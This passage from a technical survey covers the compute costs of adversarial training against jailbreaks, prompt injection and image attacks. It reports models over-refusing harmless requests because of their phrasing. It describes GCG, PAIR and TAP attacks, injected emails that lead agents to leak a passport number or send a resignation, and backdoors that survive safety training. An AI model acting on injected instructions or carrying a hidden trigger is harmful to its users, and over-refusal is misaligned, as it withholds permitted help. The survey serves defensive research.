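The slope also doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender's compute is used once and protects the model on every input, while the attacker's covers only one attempt. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average for each success.

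### Whether larger models favour the defender

When attacker and defender both use more compute on the same model, the attacker benefits. But a larger model needs a smaller share of its pretraining compute for the same protection, and an attacker needs a larger share to break it. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

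Howe and colleagues' own results give some reasons for doubt. Their plots for adversarially trained Pythia models stop at 6.7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Large models kept their initial advantage but gained proportionally no more from adversarial training than small ones did, and the differences between sizes were smaller for Qwen2.5. A developer who already has a model can't use this trend, because more adversarial training only moves that model along a line with a slope below 1.

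GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and Howe and colleagues think that methods which attack a model's internal calculations directly might improve the slope for the defender. Combining adversarial training with other defences could also help, but the study did not test such combinations.

### How the defender's compute grows with size

The case for larger models depends on how fast the cost of defending them grows. In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated this from Howe and colleagues' published data. Canale preregistered the analysis, publicly fixing the method and code before examining any outcome, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a preferred answer.

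Canale used the Spam results for eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The cost of defending a model was all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until 128 iterations of GCG succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The attack's success rate also had to stay below that level at the next tested checkpoint, and the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs, two at each size, reached the target.

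The compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the exponent has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$. The two exponents are consistent, because each example takes compute roughly proportional to $N$, which implies an exponent for compute of about $1 - 0.42 = 0.58$.

| Quantity | Growth with $N$ | Model 10 times as large | From 7.6 million to 2.6 billion |
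|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | $N^{-0.42}$ | 0.38 times | About a twelfth |
| Compute for adversarial training | $N^{0.60}$ | 4 times | About 33 times |
| Pretraining compute | $N$ | 10 times | About 340 times |
| Adversarial training as a share of pretraining | $N^{-0.40}$ | 0.4 times | About a tenth, from 0.3% to 0.03% |

Defending the largest model therefore takes far more compute than defending the smallest, but pretraining compute grows much faster with model size, so the defence adds proportionally less. For classifiers of this kind, adversarial training adds very little to the compute a developer has already used.

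The result also supports Howe and colleagues' suggestion about larger models. Running 128 iterations of GCG takes compute proportional to $N$, so the attacker's compute rises about 340-fold between the smallest and largest models, while the defender's rises only 33-fold. Even so, a single attack of 128 iterations on a 300-token prompt takes at most about 0.0006% of pretraining compute, or a fiftieth of what it took to defend the largest model. An attacker who writes strings by hand, or finds them on a small model and reuses them on a large one, may avoid the increase in compute.

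### How far to trust the estimate

The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly. Canale thinks this probably inflated their costs, which would make the growth with size look slower than it is. The four smallest models all followed the same schedule, and the exponent for those alone is 0.25. But its interval, $-0.37$ to 0.87, is too wide to show much about whether the recipe matters.

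Two runs per size are also too few to estimate well how much the results vary by chance. The results typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. Using only one run per size gave exponents of 0.65 and 0.55, and leaving out one size at a time gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66. Changing the target to 5% gave 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47. The estimate is therefore fairly stable within this dataset, although none of these checks removes the problem with the recipe.

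There was also weak evidence that the exponent rises with size ($p = 0.06$). If it does, a line fitted to small models will underestimate the cost of defending large ones. The largest model in the analysis had 2.6 billion parameters, so applying the formula to models hundreds of times larger would be risky.

Canale repeated the analysis on three other tasks and found exponents of 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength. All are below 1, but after a correction for multiple analyses, the interval for WordLength was too wide to meet the preregistered standard for saying that scale helps.

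The choice of attack in training mattered more than any of these variations. None of the models trained with RandomToken reached the 10% target against GCG. GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. A developer who trains on too weak an attack may never reach the target, however many examples they use.

Canale also ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5, this time with the same training recipe at every size. It measured the compute needed to correct risky answers to questions about matters such as power-seeking, rather than to defend classifiers against attacks. That compute grew as $N^{0.48}$ for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was higher in exploratory fits to only the larger models, which again suggests caution about extrapolating from small models.

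In another part of the pilot, Canale planted a backdoor in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger in the prompt. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size with 128 to 256 examples, but in four of the five models the backdoor survived 4,096 examples without the trigger.

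## Chat models and agents: training against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Unlike a classifier, which can give only two answers, a chat model can write almost anything, and its developer wants it to refuse harmful requests however a user words them. To train a chat model adversarially, the developer attacks it until it complies, then trains it to refuse. As with the classifiers, most of the compute goes into finding the attacks. Since 2023, researchers have reduced the compute needed by altering the numbers inside the model instead of the text it reads.

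### Why text attacks take more compute

Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Swapping one token for another changes the model's calculations abruptly, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. GCG therefore has to test many candidate tokens at every step.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, were among the first to test whether defences from image classification would work on chat models. The GCG attack they used builds a 20-token string over 500 steps, using two models at once. It evaluates each model 513 times per step, or 513,000 evaluations in total. One to five gradient computations can be enough for an image attack, and Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes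 five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

Generating attacks like this during training would have taken too much computation, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts that people had written while testing an earlier model. This hardly helped. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against a model trained without these prompts and 95% to 96% of the time against models trained with them. The test was weak, though, because the training barely taught the models to refuse harmful requests even when there was no attack. When they also trained a model away from the harmful answers, it repeated the same word in reply to almost everything.

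### R2D2: keeping a pool of attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for jailbreaks, found a way to use GCG in training. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took them 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by improving old attacks instead of starting again for every batch. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the harmful reply it is meant to produce, and repeats three steps:

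1. The computer draws eight attacks from the pool and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. It trains the model on the improved attacks, together with ordinary conversations that keep the model useful.
3. It returns the attacks to the pool. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The loss has three parts:

$$L = -\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr) - \log p(r\mid x) + L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

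Here $x$ is the attacked prompt, $t$ the harmful reply, $r$ a fixed refusal, and $p$ the probability the model gives to each reply. The first term trains the model to make the harmful reply less likely, the second trains it to make the refusal more likely, and the third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations.

The 500 training updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

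GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with ordinary safety training. The two models have different origins, so R2D2 may not account for the whole difference. R2D2 protected less well against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary language. Llama 2 7B Chat was more robust on average across all the attacks in the benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different kinds of attack.

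### Attacking embeddings and activations

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can calculate with. Embeddings can change by small amounts, as pixels can. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), the attack adds a change $\delta$ to the embeddings of the prompt and adjusts it in the direction that makes the harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely:

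$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta \log p(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\bigr)$$

This is nearly the same rule as PGD on images, with a similar limit on the size of the change. Ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model. The five GCG steps in R2D2 take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, about 128 times as many in total.

The altered embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so no user could send them. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on them would also help a model resist attacks that people can type, using two versions of the method on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT adds ordinary conversations to the training data, as R2D2 does, while CAPO keeps the model useful by penalizing it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

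The protection carried over to text, but unevenly. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a similar model trained with CAT, but it still worked often against two other CAT models. The small model Phi-3-Mini, trained with CAPO, resisted every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 harmful requests, so the true attack success rate could still be about 7%. The same training without the attacks gave no extra robustness, which shows that the attacks produced the gain.

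Latent adversarial training attacks the model at deeper layers by changing its activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this at four layers spread through the network. They expected it to help because deeper layers represent more abstract features than individual tokens. They combined these attacks with embedding attacks and compared the result with plain refusal training, which uses harmful requests but no attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

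| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no attack | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

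Refusal training alone stopped most of the token-based attacks, but PAIR succeeded more often after it than before. Adding the internal attacks to the training lowered PAIR's success rate too. This took nine times as much compute as refusal training and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The reported attack success rates may be too high because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but the researchers still found prompts by hand that broke the model.

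### How large the saving is

Estimates of the compute saved over R2D2 range from 5-fold to more than 700-fold, depending on what researchers count. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives one of these estimates, based on a comparison of the methods on classifiers.

| Comparison with R2D2 | What the researchers counted | Saving |
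|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues | Forward and backward passes | 300 times |
| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | Forward and backward passes | 708 times |
| Embedding and latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues | Forward and backward passes | 729 times |
| Embedding and latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues | GPU-hours | 36 times |
| Latent attacks on classifiers, He and colleagues | Estimated FLOPs per training step | 5 to 22 times |

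Counting passes probably exaggerates the practical saving, since a GPU can test many of GCG's candidates at once. The estimate also depends on the length of the R2D2 run, which Xhonneux and colleagues assumed to be 2,000 updates but Mazeika and colleagues describe as 500. With 500, the saving for CAPO would be about 75-fold. The 36-fold saving in GPU-hours is still large, and it is the best guide to what a developer would pay.

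Even the more compute-intensive method uses little compute compared with pretraining. If each pass covers 200 tokens and the developer pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, the longer R2D2 run takes about 0.6% of the pretraining compute and CAPO about 0.002%. These runs used small models and narrow sets of harmful requests, so a commercial developer would need more compute, but it is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

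### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a low attack success rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of over-refusal. Common tests of ability can miss over-refusal. For example, researchers usually run MMLU without chat formatting, so a model that refuses most requests in a chat can still score well on it.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked this with 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones used in training. The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions, but it answered both when they began with "Could you please". It had learned to refuse requests based more on their style than their content. The models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of the harmless requests, although the researchers noticed that they had the same sensitivity to wording.

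Sheshadri and colleagues found much less over-refusal when they applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat with their own data. The original model complied with 97.6% of harmless requests. Compliance fell to 93.6% after refusal training, 93.8% after R2D2, 94.4% after training with embedding attacks and 96.2% when they added latent attacks. The methods differ by about as much as the runs do, so these results don't establish a ranking. The contrast with the earlier R2D2 model suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the training data and the starting model, and that a model can become more robust without refusing many more harmless requests.

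### Reducing the cost further on classifiers

In latent adversarial training with eight attack steps, the attack still uses about two thirds of the compute. He et al. reduced the compute needed for both the attack and the model update. They built a smaller copy of the model by removing a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, keeping those that most affected the loss. They then searched for attacks on the copy and applied them to the full model. For the update, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small module that corrects the activations at one layer.

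This method took 29.6% fewer FLOPs per training step than standard latent adversarial training, averaged over three models. The developer trains only 0.0118% as many parameters as the model contains. The team also measured peak memory use on two of the models, where it fell by 57% and 74%. The table gives the results for classifying film reviews, with GCG limited to ten steps.

| Model | Saving in FLOPs per step | GCG success, standard latent training | GCG success, cheaper method |
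|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% |

He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate, but on every model attacks succeeded at least twice as often as with standard training. Without a defence, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. A developer who is short of memory may accept that loss, but one with enough memory for standard training gets much better protection for a fairly small increase in compute. Shrinking the copy further doesn't work. On the Pythia model, removing half of the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%.

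In one of their tests, attacks on activations were a poor substitute for attacks on text. The task was to compare two short passwords, and GCG succeeded 88% of the time after standard latent training and 52% of the time after the lower-compute method, but only 4% of the time after R2D2. The attack string in this task is almost as long as the prompt, so small changes to the activations may not resemble its effect. The study covers only classifiers, and nobody has yet shown that the lower-compute method protects a chat model from jailbreaks.

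### Retraining Gemini against prompt injection

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser, on a user's behalf. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't protect it from prompt injection, because the hidden instruction may be harmless. Forwarding an email, for example, is a normal task when the user asks for it, so the model has to identify who gave the instruction.

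*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models to resist these attacks. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarize the latest email, which comes from the attacker and contains instructions to send the attacker the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function with the attacker's address and the correct number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same injected text has to work in many conversations.

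This target is narrower than that of a jailbreak, for which many different harmful replies would do, but it was still cheap to reach. The team's automated attacks included TAP, in which a language model writes many versions of the instruction and develops the most promising ones. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, TAP succeeded almost every time in nearly all settings, usually within a few thousand queries. A highly successful attack cost less than 10 dollars. Having a language model write the text avoids the long search over tokens that made GCG take so much computation.

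The team used these attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They ran the automated attacks on these conversations, then had a language model use the successful texts as examples to write thousands more.
3. They generated safe replies by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept those that ignored the hidden instruction and still did what the user had asked.
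4. They trained the new model on the attacks and safe replies, and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own replies.
5. They attacked the new model, first with old attacks and then with ones developed against it.

The training looked very successful against old attacks. On a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used tools absent from the training data. The team then ran adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model under attack. The training data included attacks through email but none through calendar events.

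| Route | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic, which also rewrites ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, but its size varies greatly between types of attack. Training stopped nearly all attacks that rely on strange strings of tokens, while the best attack in ordinary language still worked almost every time through the calendar. Even after the training, TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find that text, fewer than against Gemini 2.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability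 made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

Combining defences worked much better. Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate through the calendar to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning takes almost no compute, but it can interfere when a user wants the agent to share private information.

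### Browser agents and what developers disclose

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to ITPro, OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritises attacks that currently succeed. This directs training compute to where the agent is weakest, though not necessarily to the attacks criminals are most likely to use.

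The attacker can look for harm that unfolds over tens or hundreds of steps. In an example reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, it placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the next version against such attacks. The company doesn't expect the cycle to end, and Fortune (2025) quotes it as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

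Anthropic also exposes its Claude models to injections in simulated web pages during training. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reports that the company's adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5. That figure includes the effect of other safeguards, and Anthropic still called the remaining risk meaningful. The figure can't be compared directly with Google DeepMind's results, because each company designed its own attacks and scenarios.

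These companies disclose much less about cost than academic researchers do. Shi and colleagues give the price of an attack and the number of queries it took, but not the compute used to train Gemini against it, the exact number of training examples or the staff time. They report no noticeable loss of ability and cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public ranking of chat models. They don't compare the model with a version trained without the attacks, so outsiders can't check how much the training reduced its usefulness.

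Finding attacks is one part of the cost of adversarial training. At 10 dollars each, finding attacks for 1,000 scenarios would cost roughly 10,000 dollars, which is trivial for a large developer. Repeating the training and testing for every new model probably costs far more.

### Spending compute on each answer

Developers can also spend the compute when the model answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and the developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), without any adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. Exceptions included requests where it was unclear whether the rules allowed an answer. The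 researchers also found attacks that made the model reason too little or unproductively.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step was another chance to produce something harmful.

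Adversarial training uses extra compute once per model, while longer reasoning uses it on every answer, including answers to harmless requests. If the defence adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each answer, then on the earlier assumption of 200 tokens per pass, the extra reasoning uses as much compute as the whole CAPO run after about 110,000 answers, and as much as the longer R2D2 run after about 33 million. A service that gives a million answers a day would reach the first total in under three hours and the second in about a month. Longer reasoning is therefore easiest to justify for a few high-risk actions, such as sending money or private data, or where the user needs it anyway to get a good answer.

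## Image classifiers facing several kinds of attack at once

Gemini's training against prompt injection stopped attacks made of random tokens far better than attacks written in ordinary sentences. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, which is easier to measure because researchers can define each kind of change exactly. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that could change every colour value by up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of the attacked images correctly. Its accuracy was about 19% when the attacker could make a few large changes instead, and about 9% when the attacker could rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

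The limit on large changes applies to the sum of all the changes ($\ell_1$), which could be at most 7.8 with colour values running from 0 to 1. That is enough to switch seven colour values completely, or to move all 3,072 by less than 1/255 each. Moving every value by 4/255 adds up to about 48, or about six times the limit. Each attacker can therefore make changes that the other can't.

Training against one type of attack can give some protection against another. A network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on a few large changes still had 53.4% accuracy against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which makes many tiny changes and limits the change to each value separately. But a developer can't count on this, and has to decide how to judge a model that resists some attacks better than others.

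### Average, worst-case and weighted error

Let $R_i$ be a model's error rate under attack type $i$, and let there be $n$ types. There are three common ways to combine the rates:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i R_i$$

The average weights all attack types equally, while the worst case counts only the type that does the most harm. In the likelihood-weighted sum, $p_i$ is the share of attacks that belong to type $i$, so common attacks count for more. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum for a defender who knows how often attackers choose each type. Multiplying each term by the damage a successful attack causes would make the sum a measure of expected loss.

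The three objectives can favour different models. In this invented example, 80% of attacks use tiny changes, 10% use a few large changes and 10% use rotations.

| Model | Tiny changes | Large changes | Rotations | Average | Worst | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | **36%** |
| B | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% | **48%** | 48% |
| C | 45% | 20% | 65% | **43.3%** | 65% | 44.5% |

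A developer who minimizes the average error would choose C, one who minimizes the worst case would choose B, and one who weights each attack type by its likelihood would choose A. The weights don't have to be exact, because if the other two types stay equally common, A has the lowest weighted error as long as tiny changes make up more than about 54% of attacks. But if attackers stop using tiny changes, A's error rises to 60%.

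Researchers usually report a stricter version of the worst case, in which the attacker picks the most harmful type of attack for each image. A model's union accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly against this attacker. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy against any single type, and it is often lower. If one attack fools a model on 30% of images and another fools it on a different 30%, the model's accuracy is 70% against each attack, but its union accuracy is 40%.

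### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one model could resist every type of attack if it had enough training. They call two types of attack mutually exclusive perturbations if resisting one means being vulnerable to the other. For a problem with two classes, the formal condition is that every possible model has an average error of at least one half across the two types, which is no better than giving the same answer to every input.

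They proved that such pairs exist, using the same problem Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. With the earlier numbers, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features average 0.03 for one class and $-0.03$ for the other.

As before, shifting every feature by 0.06 reverses only the weak ones. An attacker whose changes can add up to 2 can reverse only the strong one. Applying the full change to the strong feature turns $+1$ into $-1$, but spreading it over the weak features lowers their average only from 0.03 to 0.0298.

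| Features the model uses | Error under many tiny changes | Error under one large change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Weak features only | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

A cleverer combination of features can't help either. Suppose the model receives an input whose strong feature is $+1$ and whose weak features average $-0.03$. An attacker could have produced it from a positive-class input by reversing the weak features with tiny changes, or from a negative-class input by flipping the strong feature with one large change. These two groups of attacked inputs have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the classes swapped, so the average error can't fall below one half.

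Defending against rotations and shifts conflicts with defending against tiny changes in nearly the same way. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, for example, give $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions. A model that relies on the strong feature can't reliably distinguish it from the others after the move. If the model ignores every position the strong feature could occupy, it has to rely on the remaining weak features, which the tiny changes reverse. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

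The proof applies only to this artificial problem. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that real classifiers learn superficial patterns with similar properties. But photographs contain far more information than one strong feature and many weak ones, and some of it may remain useful under both attacks.

### Results on photographs and digits

To test this on real images, Tramèr and Boneh generated an attack of every type for each training image. Their "avg" strategy trains the network on all the attacked versions, and their "max" strategy trains it only on the version with the highest loss. The table gives union accuracy. The last column is the highest a single network could reach if it matched, on each type, a specialist network trained against that type alone.

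| Dataset and attacks | Best specialist | "Avg" | "Max" | Highest without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny and large changes | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, tiny changes and rotations | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, tiny changes and rotations | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Training on both types of attack works, especially when one of them is rotation. The remaining shortfall of 5 to 8 points is much smaller than the theoretical example might suggest. The two strategies give similar results, partly because the networks classify most images either correctly under both attacks or wrongly under both. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so much of the difficulty is in classifying new images, as it is with a single type of attack.

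Defending against three types of attack at once proved much harder on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against attacks that make tiny changes to pixels, attacks limited by the sum of their changes, and attacks limited by the overall distance between images ($\ell_2$). It reached only 52% union accuracy, partly because of gradient masking, in which training makes gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model robust. The network's first layer learned to treat any pixel below a certain brightness as black. Most MNIST pixels are black, so this erased tiny changes. An attacker who can make a few large changes can push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow towards such a change. The network therefore seemed robust during training, but attacks that use trial and error instead of gradients broke it.

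An attacker may also combine types of attack instead of choosing one. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting the budget between types, for example using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted change in pixel values. The "max" network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining tiny and large pixel changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

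### One attack for several limits

Running a separate attack for each type can miss the worst change, because each search takes account of only its own limit. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the searches in a method called multi steepest descent. At every step:

1. The computer finds the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
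2. It makes one candidate for each type by taking the best step for that type and moving the result back within that type's limit.
3. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there.

So the attack can begin with a few large changes and continue with many small ones. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 on the change to each colour value, 0.5 on the overall distance and 12 on the sum of the changes. They tested it with many different attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

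| Training | Clean accuracy | Each value | Distance | Sum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Distance only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, "avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, "max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

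The "max" strategy had a lower union accuracy here than the "avg" strategy, even though it targets the worst case directly. On MNIST, "max" did better, with 42.1% against 34.9% for "avg", while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. The simpler strategies also needed more tuning. Only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for "max" on MNIST gave more than 40% union accuracy, whereas about 40% of those for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%. Repeating training to find good settings adds to its cost.

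The value of broader protection depends on which attacks a developer expects. The network trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value is 2.7 points more accurate on those attacks than the network trained with multi steepest descent, but 37 points less accurate on attacks that limit the sum of the changes. If these are the only two kinds of attack, the first network has higher average accuracy only when more than 93% of attacks are the kind it trained on. It would also take much less compute to train.

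### How extra types multiply the cost

As before, training against one type of attack with ten attack steps takes 23 units of compute per image. The "max" strategy adds 20 units for each further type, because each needs a separate attack. The "avg" strategy adds 23, because the network also trains on each attacked version. Multi steepest descent uses the same gradient for every type, so each further type adds only 10 units, for one forward pass per step to compare the candidates.

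| Types of attack | "Max" | "Avg" | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 63 | 69 | 53 |
| 9 | 183 | 207 | 113 |

(The last column leaves out the comparison when there is only one candidate, and the "max" column leaves out one comparison at the end.) Covering nine types with separate attacks would take about 61 times as much compute as ordinary training. Multi steepest descent adds less compute per type, but the total still rises in proportion to the number of types. It also works only for changes that an attacker can add to the pixel values in small gradient steps, which excludes rotations. Tramèr and Boneh raise a similar doubt about whether "free" training, which saves compute by reusing gradients, extends to attacks that PGD can't find.

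### Weights learned during training

The "avg" strategy fixes equal weights in advance, and "max" puts all the weight on one attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, let the weights change during training. For $K$ types of attack, with changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that add up to 1, their objective is

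$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{w,\,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2\right]$$

The attacker now chooses the weights as well as the changes, and gives more weight to whichever attack currently does the most harm. The last term penalizes unequal weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two attacks produce losses of 2 and 1, the best weights for the attacker are 0.6 and 0.4 when $\gamma = 5$. When $\gamma = 1$, the first attack gets all the weight, as under "max". A very large $\gamma$ keeps the weights equal, as under "avg".

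Without the penalty, the weights would jump from one attack to another and make training unstable. After each network update, the computer takes several small steps that adjust the altered images and the weights together.

Learned weights gave slightly higher union accuracy than equal weights. On MNIST, with limits on the change to each value and on the overall distance, they raised the union accuracy of a simple network from 72.23% to 73.43% and that of a second network from 84.29% to 84.82%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a term that pushes the two attacks to alter the image in different directions. With that term, the accuracies for equal and learned weights were within 0.2 points of each other on both networks.

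Learned weights differ from likelihood weights because they depend on how much error each attack causes, not on how often attackers would use it. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the overall distance, the attack under that limit became stronger and its learned weight rose, although its likelihood of use had not changed. In the invented example above, learned weights for model A would move towards large changes and rotations, which have the highest error rates, while likelihood weights would keep 80% on tiny changes. A developer can compute learned weights from the model alone, but likelihood weights require evidence about real attackers.

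Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, also use weights, but they give them to individual images and consider only one type of attack. Their concern is an attacker who concentrates on the images that are easiest to get wrong. They measure an image's margin, which is the probability the model gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives a wrong one, and multiply the loss by

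$$e^{-\alpha\,\times\,\text{margin}}$$

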